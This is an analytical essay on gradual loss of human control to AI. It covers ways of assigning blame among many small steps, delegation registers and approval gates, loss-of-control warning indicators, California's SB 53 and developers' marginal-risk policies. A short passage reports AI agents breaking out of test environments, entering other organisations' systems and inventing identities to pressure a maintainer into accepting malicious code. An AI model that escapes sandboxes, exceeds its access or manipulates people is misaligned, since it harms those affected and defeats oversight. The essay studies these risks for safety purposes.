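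The rates are doubtful. Sahoo takes them from research on outsourcing, privatised prisons, defence contracting and memory, and doesn't always convert them correctly. For example, Sahoo cites an experiment in which people's accuracy at correcting an AI fell by 10–15% a month, then suggests nearly the same figures as an annual rate. A loss of 10% a month compounds to about 72% a year. Sahoo also cites a 2009 psychology paper, "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", as evidence that unused skills fade, but the paper is about short-term memory and argues that it doesn't decay with time.

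Sahoo tests the argument against US federal spending on prevention, which he reports fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after inflation. He puts these sums at about 86% and 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right, since the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. Even a correct figure would measure only spending, and an agency can lose its experts while its budget stays constant. Sahoo acknowledges that the rates are uncertain and calls for at least 30 years of data from ten or more institutions. The model's great advantage is that it gives definite answers, so readers can find and correct these problems.

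Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, offer mostly notation. They define a system's "decision-energy density" as the rate at which it makes decisions, multiplied by their average impact and by how widely they take effect. They then state that the chance of tracing an action back to a person is at most

β / (1 + γE)

where *E* is the total for all AI systems. They give no values for β and γ and no unit for impact, so the formula expresses only the idea that responsibility gets harder to trace as AI makes more decisions. One of their other formulas does compute something. If each of *N* independent actions has a probability *p* of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such contribution is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. A million actions with a one in a million chance each give 63%. An analyst would still need a value for *p*, and copies of one model are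 unlikely to fail independently.

According to Shu and Wei's main result, a "boundary stabilization theorem", people stay in control if AI systems can't take irreversible decisions, can't directly control critical resources, and can't expand their own powers faster than a small fixed rate. This is a sensible design rule, but the theorem mostly restates its assumptions, because the first two conditions already reserve the most important powers for people. The third condition is also weaker than it looks, because powers that grow by a small amount every year eventually exceed any limit. Somebody outside the system therefore has to stop the growth at some point. The theorem doesn't explain why anyone would, which is the main question about gradual disempowerment.

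*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is more open about its limits. Its authors, Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki, write the gap between what AI can do and what people can control as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

They call this "conceptual shorthand" because neither quantity has an agreed scale. Someone who measured AI's capability in tasks per hour and human control in number of trained inspectors could not subtract one from the other. They add that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may be stronger than necessary. They assign no probabilities, and they insist that each step towards permanent disempowerment needs its own evidence. For example, delegation alone doesn't show that people have lost the ability to reverse it.

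### The missing rates

The mathematics for following a slow decline between decisions has existed for more than thirty years, but hardly anyone has measured how fast the decline goes. The answers depend heavily on that speed. In the agency with ten sign-offs, the date at which recovery fails changes as follows:

| Ability lost per removed sign-off each year | One removal every year | Removals stop after the third |
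|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 years | 12.6 years |
| 4% | 5.4 years | 6.8 years |
| 8% | 3.7 years | 3.9 years |

Stopping after the third removal gives the agency almost five more years at 2% but hardly helps at 8%. So an analyst who can't distinguish 2% from 8% can't tell managers how much they would gain by stopping.

The threshold is uncertain too. If recovery failed at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the agency that stopped at three would have 5.3 years, and if it failed at 0.4, the agency would have 8.6 years. Siu mentions a similar difficulty with some gas-cooled reactors, whose overheated fuel releases radioactive material gradually, so engineers disagree about what "core damage" should mean.

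Nuclear engineers also struggle to find numbers for their dynamic models. According to Siu, there are very few data on some quantities, others could be observed but haven't been, and a few, such as what an operator believes is happening, can't be observed directly. He adds that quantities may depend on each other, so varying them separately can create impossible combinations. The agency's rates of loss and recovery are probably linked in this way, because the experts whose departure speeds up the loss would have done the training.

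Siu knew of no current decision about a US nuclear plant that relied on these newer dynamic tools, and he warned their developers that more detail doesn't necessarily make a model more realistic. The field is still building shared test problems, such as the one in *Development of a Station Blackout Benchmark Case Study*, by O'Leary, Nassar and colleagues. If dynamic PRA is this hard to apply to reactors, where engineers understand the physics well, a detailed dynamic model of a whole society would be mostly guesses.

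Measurement could help a single agency, but slowly. Suppose the true rate is 4% and a yearly exercise measures ability with a standard error of 0.05. In the first year ability falls by only 0.04, which the agency couldn't distinguish from chance. After three years it has fallen by 0.21, which is large enough to detect. But an estimate of the rate from the agency's first and latest results would still have a 95% range of about 1.4% to 6.6%. Over that range, if the agency removes no more sign-offs, recovery could fail between 4.5 and 18 years after the first removal. Ten agencies that pooled their results could narrow this to between about six and eight years, provided all ten lost ability at the same rate and had started measuring before they removed anything.

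## How much of the outcome can be assigned to one step?

If ten agencies pooled their results, they might learn how fast removing sign-offs weakens their staff, but they still wouldn't know how much of the harm to assign to one particular removal. A court might want that figure to award damages, and a risk modeller might want it to decide which sign-off to protect.

Suppose a different manager controls each of the agency's ten sign-offs, and the agency loses control of its payments once any seven managers drop theirs. If all ten drop theirs, how much of the loss is due to one of them, say Maria?

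### Why "but for" gives everyone zero

Lawyers usually start with the "but for" test, which says an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If Maria had kept her sign-off, the other nine would still have been removed and the agency would still have lost control, so removing hers fails the test. The other nine removals fail for the same reason, so by this test none of the ten caused the loss. This is called overdetermination, which means there are more causes than are necessary to produce the outcome, so it would still happen if any one of them were absent.

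The test for a decisive step is also a but-for test, meaning that a step passes only if the outcome would not have happened without it. A step that fails may still have contributed to the outcome. An AI company can likewise put its model's contribution at zero if it counts only what the model adds to dangers that its rivals already create.

The UK Supreme Court faced this problem in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021). Businesses had claimed on their insurance for losses during the Covid-19 lockdowns, and some policies covered only disease within 25 miles of the premises. The insurers argued that cases elsewhere would have led the government to impose the same restrictions anyway. The court rejected this argument, using the example of 20 people who push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single person was necessary or could have done it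 alone, but the court thought it absurd to conclude that nobody's actions destroyed the bus.

They thought the main fault of the but-for test was that it counts too many things as causes. A cargo lost in a storm at sea would have been safe if there had been no storm, but also if nobody had decided to build the ship. Likewise, the agency would have kept control if it had not decided to buy its first computer.

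### Belonging to a sufficient set

Maria's removal does pass a test that the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed in 1985. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* explains that Wright built on earlier work by Hart and Honoré and by Mackie, and defined a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). Maria's removal and any six others are enough for the loss, but those six alone are not. Her removal belongs to 84 of the 120 possible sets of seven, and belonging to one would be enough to pass the test.

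The NESS test has only two results, yes or no, and very small contributions can pass it. Wright argued that someone who pours a teaspoon of water into a flooding river contributes to the flood. If a million people had each poured a teaspoon, denying that any of them contributed would leave the flood without a cause. He would not make someone who poured one teaspoon pay, but he regards that as a judgement about responsibility rather than causation. He still separates causation from responsibility and liability in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021). The UK Supreme Court disagreed with his view that causation is purely a question of fact, and held that whether one of very many events counts as a cause depends on the context in which someone asks.

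The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl approached the problem with equations. An analyst lists the relevant variables and writes down how each depends on the others. For the agency, let each *R* be 1 if that manager drops the sign-off and 0 if not. The loss *L* is then

L = 1 if R₁ + R₂ + … + R₁₀ ≥ 7, and 0 otherwise

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) compares three versions of the definition. The first two let the analyst change some of the other facts before asking the but-for question, subject to conditions that rule out some absurd results. If three other managers had kept their sign-offs, there would have been only seven removals and the loss would have depended on Maria's, so hers counts as a cause. The newest version lets the analyst hold other facts as they were but not change them, which makes Maria's removal only "part of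 a cause". The full cause is any group of four removals, because at least four managers would have had to act differently to save the agency.

The newest version is probably the most useful for the dispute about gradual disempowerment. Any four managers who agreed to keep their sign-offs would have been a decisive coalition, and there are 210 such groups. The critics are right that people could have prevented the loss, even though no manager could have done it alone.

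So far the order of the removals has made no difference. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. The two children look the same in a model that records only who threw, so the analyst has to add variables for whose rock hit. For the agency, the analyst can add the dates of the removals. Only seven sign-offs had gone by the day of the seventh removal. Each of those seven removals therefore passes the but-for test for why the agency had lost control by that day, and the last three came too late to contribute.

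### From causes to shares

To measure how much each cause matters, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility as

1 / (N + 1)

where *N* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this act. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote already decides the result, so *N* is 0 and the degree is 1. If he wins 11–0, five others would have to switch first, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. Three other managers would have to keep their sign-offs before the loss depended on Maria's, so her degree is 1/4.

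The ten managers' degrees of responsibility add up to 2.5, so Maria's 1/4 can't be her share of the loss. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the measure "does not act like probability at all". Maria's degree shows how far she was from being able to prevent the loss by herself. Chockler and Halpern suggest that engineers could use the measure to check for fault tolerance, since a component with a high degree of responsibility has too little backup. In the agency, the managers' decisions backed each other up in producing the loss, because any three managers could have changed their minds without preventing it.

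A rule that does divide the loss into shares comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide what a group of people achieve together. Imagine that the ten managers act in a random order, and assign the whole loss to whoever makes the seventh removal. The Shapley value is each manager's average over every possible order. Maria comes seventh in one order out of ten, so her share is 1/10. The same answer comes from counting the 84 groups of six managers who could act before her:

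84 × (6! × 3!) / 10! = 1/10

Shapley values add up to the whole outcome. Two people in the same position get the same share, and someone whose act never makes a difference gets nothing.

The managers actually acted in only one order, though. A historian might assign the whole loss to the seventh manager, because her step completed it, and none to the six before her. This identifies the day control was lost, but it is a poor guide to responsibility, since she did exactly what the others did and may not have known that she was seventh. The Shapley value avoids this problem by ignoring the real order, which is a drawback if the order mattered, for instance if the first manager persuaded the rest.

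| Method | Each of the first six | The seventh | Each of the last three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But for, if the outcome is that control was lost at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| But for, if the outcome is that control was lost by the seventh removal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2.5 |
| Shapley value | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1 |
| The step that completed the loss | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

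Shares that add up to the whole may not show how many contributors a regulator would have had to stop. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, a second dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, stopping either company would have saved them. If it takes only 50, a regulator would have had to stop both. Each company's Shapley value is 1/2 in both cases, but its degree of responsibility is 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

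None of these figures accounts for what Maria knew. Chockler and Halpern have a separate measure for this, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. In their example, one member of a ten-person firing squad has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The shooter with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

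Suppose Maria thought that each of the other nine managers was equally likely to drop or keep a sign-off. Her degree of responsibility would be 1 if exactly six others dropped theirs, 1/2 if seven did, 1/3 if eight did and 1/4 if all nine did. Weighted by their chances, these give

(84 × 1 + 36 × 1/2 + 9 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/4) / 512 ≈ 0.21

If she thought each of the others had only a 10% chance of dropping theirs, her degree of blame would be almost zero. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care more about what someone should have known. If a few phone calls would have shown Maria that the chance was really 70%, her degree of blame by that standard would be 0.46. They don't claim to measure moral blame, which also depends on a person's intentions and alternatives.

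### Before the loss has happened

Risk engineers usually need to know, before anything fails, which part to worry about. Suppose each of the ten managers independently drops a sign-off with probability 0.5. The chance that at least seven do so is 176/1,024, or about 0.17.

Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, describe several measures of how much one event contributes to such a risk. Birnbaum importance is the difference between the probability of the loss if the event happens and the probability if it doesn't:

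P(loss if Maria drops hers) − P(loss if she keeps it) = 0.254 − 0.090 ≈ 0.16

This is also the chance that exactly six of the others drop theirs, which would make Maria's choice decisive. The figure doesn't depend on how likely Maria is to drop her sign-off, and Haugen and Rausand note that this may be a weakness. A removal that will almost certainly never happen can have a high Birnbaum importance.

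Haugen and Rausand define the Fussell-Vesely importance of an event as the probability, given that the loss has occurred, that at least one minimal cut set containing the event has been completed. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is just enough to cause the loss. Here the minimal cut sets are the 120 sets of seven removals. The Fussell-Vesely importance of Maria's removal is 0.74.

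The NRC's glossary uses the same name for a different measure, the fraction of the risk that would disappear if the event could not happen. For Maria's removal, that fraction is only 0.48. The two measures nearly agree when failures are rare, as they are in a reactor, but not when every removal has a 50% chance of happening.

| Measure | What it answers | Value for Maria's removal |
|---|---|---|
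| Birnbaum | How much does the chance of loss differ between her dropping the sign-off and her keeping it? | 0.16 |
| Fussell-Vesely, from cut sets | If control is lost, how likely is it that her removal belongs to a completed set of seven? | 0.74 |
| Fussell-Vesely, as the NRC defines it | What fraction of the risk would disappear if she could never drop it? | 0.48 |
| Risk achievement worth | How many times higher is the risk if she is certain to drop it? | 1.48 |

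The ten Birnbaum values add up to 1.6, and the ten cut-set values add up to 7.4. Shares of the loss would add up to 1, so none of these figures is a share. The cut-set total is the average number of removals in the cases where the agency loses control, because each case counts once for every manager who took part in it.

The figures also depend on the assumption that the managers act independently. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance of heavy budget pressure, and that each manager drops the sign-off with a probability of 90% under pressure and 10% otherwise. Each manager still has a 50% chance overall of dropping the sign-off, but the chance of losing control rises from 17% to 49%. An analyst who sees Maria drop her sign-off would raise the estimated chance of loss to 89%, and one who sees her keep it would lower the estimate to 9%. Forcing Maria's choice would change the chance of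 loss by only about 2 percentage points, far less than this gap suggests, as with the insurer that a court ordered to keep its approval.

Looking at one event at a time can also make a whole group seem unimportant. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gave this warning about the parts of nuclear plants in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the head of the NRC, and called the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary". Suppose each manager in Maria's agency independently has a 95% chance of dropping a sign-off. A law that protected only Maria's sign-off would reduce the chance of losing control from 99.9% to 99.2%, which seems barely worthwhile. A law that protected any four sign-offs would reduce it to zero, because the managers could then remove only six, too few to lose control.

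### How courts divide a loss

Courts have to answer such questions because they decide who pays. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker had developed a lung disease from breathing dust, only some of which was his employer's fault. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the employer liable because that part of the dust had made a material contribution to the disease. Turton (2015), in *Using NESS to overcome the confusion*, argues that the but-for test is inadequate and prefers NESS. She therefore thinks lawyers are asking the wrong question when they debate whether the material contribution rule is an exception to the but-for test.

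A defendant who materially contributed to a harm is liable, but that leaves open how much the defendant should pay when others contributed too. This question arose in Britain over mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Many victims had worked with asbestos for several employers, and doctors could not tell which exposure was responsible. In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords held that each employer owed only a share of the damages, in proportion to its contribution to the worker's total exposure, as the UK Supreme Court later explained. Parliament reversed this within months. Under the current rule, which the UK Supreme Court stated in a 2011 judgment, every employer who wrongfully exposed the victim to a significant quantity of asbestos is liable for all of the damages.

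Suppose a victim's damages are £200,000, and he worked with equal amounts of asbestos for ten years at one firm and five years at each of two others. The first firm is bankrupt and has no insurer. Under the *Barker* rule, he can collect £50,000 from each of the other two, or £100,000 in all. Under the current rule, he can collect the full £200,000 from either, and that firm can then try to recover some of it from the other. The choice of rule changes who bears the cost when a firm can't pay, but not how much each firm contributed to the exposure. This problem arose in *Barker*, where one of the employers was insolvent.

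In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued drug companies over injuries they blamed on DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. Many companies had made DES, and the women couldn't show whose product their mothers had taken. The Supreme Court of California ruled, four to three, that they could recover damages from each company according to its share of the market. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that the women could win without proof that any defendant had even probably caused their injuries.

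Over many cases, the market-share rule can make a company pay for about as much harm as it caused. If a drug injured 1,000 women and a company made 20% of it, that company probably injured about 200 of them. Paying each of the 1,000 women a fifth of her damages costs the company the same as paying those 200 in full.

This reasoning doesn't carry over well to the ten managers. In *Sindell*, one company had presumably caused each injury and nobody knew which. In the agency, everyone knows what each manager did, and the difficulty is that their acts combined. A permanent loss of human control would also happen only once, so errors could not even out over many cases.

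In the Covid-19 case, the UK Supreme Court refused to divide the loss. One insurer's lawyer had proposed weighing the cases of disease inside the 25-mile radius against all the cases outside it, which would nearly always have defeated the claim. The court replied that nobody could realistically split a business's loss between groups of cases, so the answer had to be all or nothing. It treated every case that had occurred before the government acted as an equally effective cause, so a single case within the radius could be enough for a claim to succeed. The court was interpreting what the insurers had promised to cover, and it might well have answered differently if it had been deciding who was at fault for the pandemic.

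### Who chooses the steps

All the figures for the agency assume that the ten removals are the only steps. Suppose an investigator finds a memo in which the agency's director allowed the managers to drop their sign-offs, and none of them could have done so without it. The memo passes the but-for test and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the investigator adds it to the list as an eleventh step, its Shapley value is 4/11, or 36%, and Maria's falls from 10% to 6.4%, even though she and the other managers did exactly the same things as before.

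An investigator can also change the shares by splitting a step. Suppose Maria dropped her sign-off for small payments in spring and for large ones in autumn, and each stage counts as half a removal. If the investigator lists these as two steps (and leaves out the memo), Maria's combined Shapley value is 12.7%, compared with 10% if she had dropped both at once.

The result also depends on which options the analyst lists for each step. Halpern describes an election that a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. Under the two older versions of the definition, the 17 supporters are causes of his victory and the two opponents are not. If the analyst adds a third candidate who received no votes, the two opponents become causes as well. This is because the analyst can now suppose that eight of the winner's supporters chose the third candidate, and an opponent who also switched to that candidate would then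 have produced a tie. The newest version avoids this result, but it doesn't specify which candidates, managers or memos to include.

According to the NRC, nuclear analysts stop breaking an event down when they reach the limit of the available failure data, and they call it a basic event. They have such data for many pumps and valves, but no comparable data exist for the handover of authority to AI. An analyst listing the steps in that handover will therefore tend to stop where the records stop. The analyst could easily divide Utah's prescription waiver into several steps, because it has signatures and published phases, but might leave out thousands of offices where staff slowly stopped reading what they approved.

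For AI, the measure should therefore depend on the purpose. A regulator deciding which sign-offs to protect needs an estimate of the effect of protecting them, preferably as a group, and a model of the pressures that the managers share. Investigators deciding who should answer for a loss need to know what each manager knew. A Shapley value of 10% could be correct without helping either the regulator or the investigators.

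Steps that nobody lists get no share under any of these methods. For the smaller benefits agency, an analyst who listed only decision events would divide the whole loss among the managers' decisions to drop approvals in 2028 and 2030, and would assign none to the retirements of 2029.

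## What should be monitored and limited under each view?

Before the retirements of 2029, the smaller benefits agency would have needed different safeguards under each view. If the danger lay in decisions, the agency would have had to record every transfer of authority and make each one harder to approve carelessly. If it lay in the accumulated state, the agency would have had to measure what its staff could still do and limit how far that ability could fall.

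### A register of delegated authority

The basic tool for controlling decisions is a register with one entry for each power that people have given to software. A useful entry would list who granted the power, its limits, when it expires and who can withdraw it. An approval gate requires a named person's consent before anyone adds a power or widens an existing one. An analyst could then draw an event tree that names the person deciding at each branch. For example, a branch labeled "the agency keeps the approval" could be relabeled "the head of payments refuses the request in June".

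Similarly, California law already requires the state's Department of Technology to inventory the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop or propose to buy, according to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). But an agency can expand what a system is allowed to do without making the inventory inaccurate, so a register also has to list each system's permissions.

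Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, give practical advice on what to check. Researchers don't yet agree on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or at what level, so Stix and colleagues concentrate on three things that people can already restrict:

- The *deployment context* is what the system does and where. Software that transcribes an army's archives carries less risk than software that helps the same army choose targets.
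- *Affordances* are the means of affecting the world that are within the system's reach, such as an email account.
- *Permissions* are what the system may do with those means. An agent might have access to a social media site but be allowed only to read posts, not to publish them.

They recommend giving a system only the affordances and permissions its task requires, and reassessing these at set intervals and when the risk changes. The hospital whose doctors slowly stopped reading prescriptions had no regular reassessment scheduled. Regular reassessment matters for gradual disempowerment because somebody then has to review old permissions even if nobody has proposed a change.

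Stix and colleagues expect that economic and strategic pressure for broader permissions will make these limits harder to keep. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that organisations may cut back on safeguards like these that are expensive or slow to develop.

A gate also needs somebody with the power to close it. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed the control structure of a typical AI company from published safety policies and regulations. They found a named controller who could expand the use of an AI system, but none who could reduce it or was responsible for pausing the system. Such people may exist inside the companies, but an outsider who drew an event tree from the documents couldn't tell who would carry out the step "the company pauses the system".

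### Warnings from AI behaviour

Cold War intelligence analysts kept lists of signs that an enemy might be about to attack. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapt this method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. An *indicator* is something analysts decide in advance to watch for, and an *indication* is evidence that it is happening. Their seven indicators include deception, resistance to shutdown, and attempts to obtain resources without authorisation. They propose a warning scale from Level 0, where nobody has observed any of these, to Level 5, where controls have fundamentally failed and harm is widespread.

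In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three recent incidents at Level 2:

- OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the production database of Hugging Face, another AI company.
- Anthropic's Claude got into the systems of three organisations during security tests, because a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet.
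- In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused.

These incidents give the critics of gradual disempowerment some support, because people could have changed each of the conditions that all three shared: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet. The maintainer's refusal is also a good example of human sign-off working. But a register would probably have missed the open connection in the Claude tests, because it lists only the access people believe they have granted, and the instructions for those tests said there was no internet access.

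The warning scale is less useful for gradual disempowerment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish loss of control *of* AI, where a system gets around its safeguards, from loss of control *to* AI, where people gradually give up their agency. Their indicators all describe the behaviour of AI systems, so if the benefits agency's software followed every instruction, the agency would stay at Level 0 even as its staff forgot how to pay benefits. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also accept that by Level 4 the systems may already be widely used.

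Analysts could apply the same method to people. One indicator could be "Staff need more than 12 days to resume payments by hand", and the agency's 16-day result in December 2029 would be an indication.

### Limits on the total

Stix and colleagues' checklist deals with individual permissions, but they also worry about the state that builds up over time. They expect society eventually to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control if they malfunction or pursue a misaligned goal. Many individually reasonable permissions could together produce this state. But they exclude human disempowerment from their study because it is so uncertain. They also compare the severity of scenarios by economic impact, which would be a poor measure of harm in a country that grew richer as its people lost influence.

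Moon and Boudreaux make four recommendations that fit the state view better:

- Researchers should test how AI systems affect people's part in decisions, which existing tests of capability and safety don't cover.
- Policymakers should consider a minimum human presence in decisions about high-stakes matters such as military operations and critical infrastructure.
- Organisations and governments should track who belongs to decisive coalitions over many years, because no single change may look catastrophic.
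- Organisations should check whether they could restore human decision-making, and keep the expertise they would need to do so.

A minimum can prevent a combination of changes that a gate would allow. Suppose AIs may never hold a majority of seats on the grants committee of Ana, Ben and Chloe. An AI could then replace Chloe, but another could not also replace Ben. A gatekeeper who considered each replacement separately might have approved both, since each adds one AI and removes one person.

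However, people who approve everything without reading it still count towards a minimum number of staff. A test of whether staff can take the work back is harder to fake, because it checks whether the payments go out. An agency could still cheat by bringing back retired staff for the day, so the test should come without notice and use only current employees.

What happens after a limit is crossed matters as much as the limit. Suppose a rule barred the benefits agency from dropping more approvals once its recovery time exceeded 12 days. Its recovery time of 16 days in 2029 would have stopped it from dropping two approvals in 2030, but dropping those made no difference to its recovery time. To shorten the recovery time, the rule would also have to make the agency retrain staff or restore the approval it dropped in 2028.

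A shared limit can even speed up the loss of human control. If a government lets 100 agencies drop 40 human sign-offs between them, each agency has a reason to drop its own before the others use up the allowance. The government could avoid this race by deciding in advance which agencies may drop theirs.

### What California counts as a catastrophe

Legislators have already had to choose between these approaches. California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, regulates developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident,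 the model must do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition clearly suits single events better than gradual change. Suppose AI prescribing software seriously injures three patients at each of 500 hospitals, through separate mistakes over a year. It has injured 1,500 people, but no more than three in any one incident. Even if a court treated the mistakes as one incident because they shared a cause, the definition wouldn't cover them, because the software hasn't helped with a weapon, committed one of the listed acts or evaded anyone's control. The definition also excludes cases where people give control away, because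 the model has not evaded them and a loss of influence is neither an injury nor damage to property.

The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Critics object that the law also doesn't cover governments' use of AI to score people in ways that can lead to fraud accusations or the loss of services (CalMatters, 2025). Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar harm with much simpler software.

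Lawmakers have good practical reasons to regulate incidents. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and the report must include the incident's date. That deadline could not sensibly apply to a country's slow loss of the ability to run its own benefits system. The law also requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year, but those frameworks cover catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

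The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to the state view. Stix and colleagues report that it covers the risk of people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. People can lose that ability without any incident, although it concerns control of a model and not of a whole economy or government.

Jackson and colleagues point out that the Californian and European rules call for risk assessments but leave the methods largely undefined. This gives a company a lot of freedom to choose what to compare its risk with.

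### A baseline that moves

A company can judge a new model by the total risk from all models in use, or only by the risk it adds (its marginal risk). Suppose existing models create a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and each new release adds 0.2 percentage points. The company could allow any release that adds no more than 0.2 points to the current risk, or it could allow releases only while the total stays at or below 2%.

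| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Allowed by the marginal rule | Allowed by the fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0% | 1.2% | Yes | Yes |
| 5th | 1.8% | 2.0% | Yes | Yes |
| 6th | 2.0% | 2.2% | Yes | No |
| 10th | 2.8% | 3.0% | Yes | No |

Under the marginal rule, the risk triples after ten releases, and every company can truthfully say that its model added only 0.2 points.

The total risk can grow even when every company estimates that it adds none. Suppose two companies are about to release models with the same dangerous ability, and either release alone would raise the yearly risk from 1% to 2%. Each company expects the other to go ahead, so each correctly calculates that its own release adds no risk, even though the risk doubles once both models are released.

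OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for severe risks, has a section on marginal risk. OpenAI summarised its position in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

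These conditions would make a quiet relaxation harder, and a public announcement would give outsiders a dated decision to examine. But the check on overall risk works only if OpenAI measures every adjustment from the same starting point. If it compares each one with conditions just after a rival's latest release, ten small adjustments could all pass. And if "more protective" means more protective than the rival, OpenAI's minimum standard falls whenever the rival's does.

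Anthropic has also made its commitments depend more on its rivals. It previously committed to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from stricter industry-wide recommendations, which it won't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always warned in earlier versions that it might revise key commitments if its rivals did not make similar ones.

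Anthropic (2026) says the periodic Risk Reports under its new policy will quantify the total risk from all the models it has deployed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the aim is to be candid about absolute risk, even when a model adds little to the risk rivals have already created. Someone would still have to combine such figures across companies.

Marginal risk is the right figure for a company that wants to know what its own refusal would achieve. A government that can bind every company needs the total risk, because it can stop all ten releases in the table.

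### When the other view is true

Suppose the benefits agency has excellent gates but the risk lies in the accumulated state. In 2028 the gatekeeper approves the request to stop checking routine payments, but the retirements of 2029 never come up for approval. The agency can show an auditor a signed approval for every power it has delegated, so everyone may worry less than they should. Carlucci and colleagues found a similar weakness in the controls on AI coding agents, where reviewers check each code change but not the combined effect.

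Gates also take staff time. If the agency reviews 500 requests a year at two hours each, it spends 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, that its staff could have spent practising payments by hand.

Measuring the state of human control can fail just as badly when the risk lies in a decision. When a Cabinet committee approved Robodebt in March 2015, Australian officials would probably have passed a test of whether they could still assess debts themselves, because they were still doing that work. A yearly test in December would have come about nine months after the approval. Even a poor result would not have shown who had left the legal advice out of the Cabinet document, or whom to stop.

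An agency that doesn't know which view is right can make renewal of the software's authority depend on the measurement. That authority could expire on a fixed date, as in Utah's prescription waiver, and a named official could renew it only if staff had recently shown that they could take the work back. If the benefits agency had given its software authority over routine payments until the end of 2029, with a limit of 12 days, the December result of 16 days would have blocked renewal. Staff would have had to start checking routine payments again, even though nobody had decided anything about the retirements.

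This works only while people can still do the job, even if slowly. In the erosion model, the larger agency could pass its point of no return years after its managers' last decision. If the authority first came up for renewal after that point, refusing to renew it would stop the payments, so almost any official would renew it.
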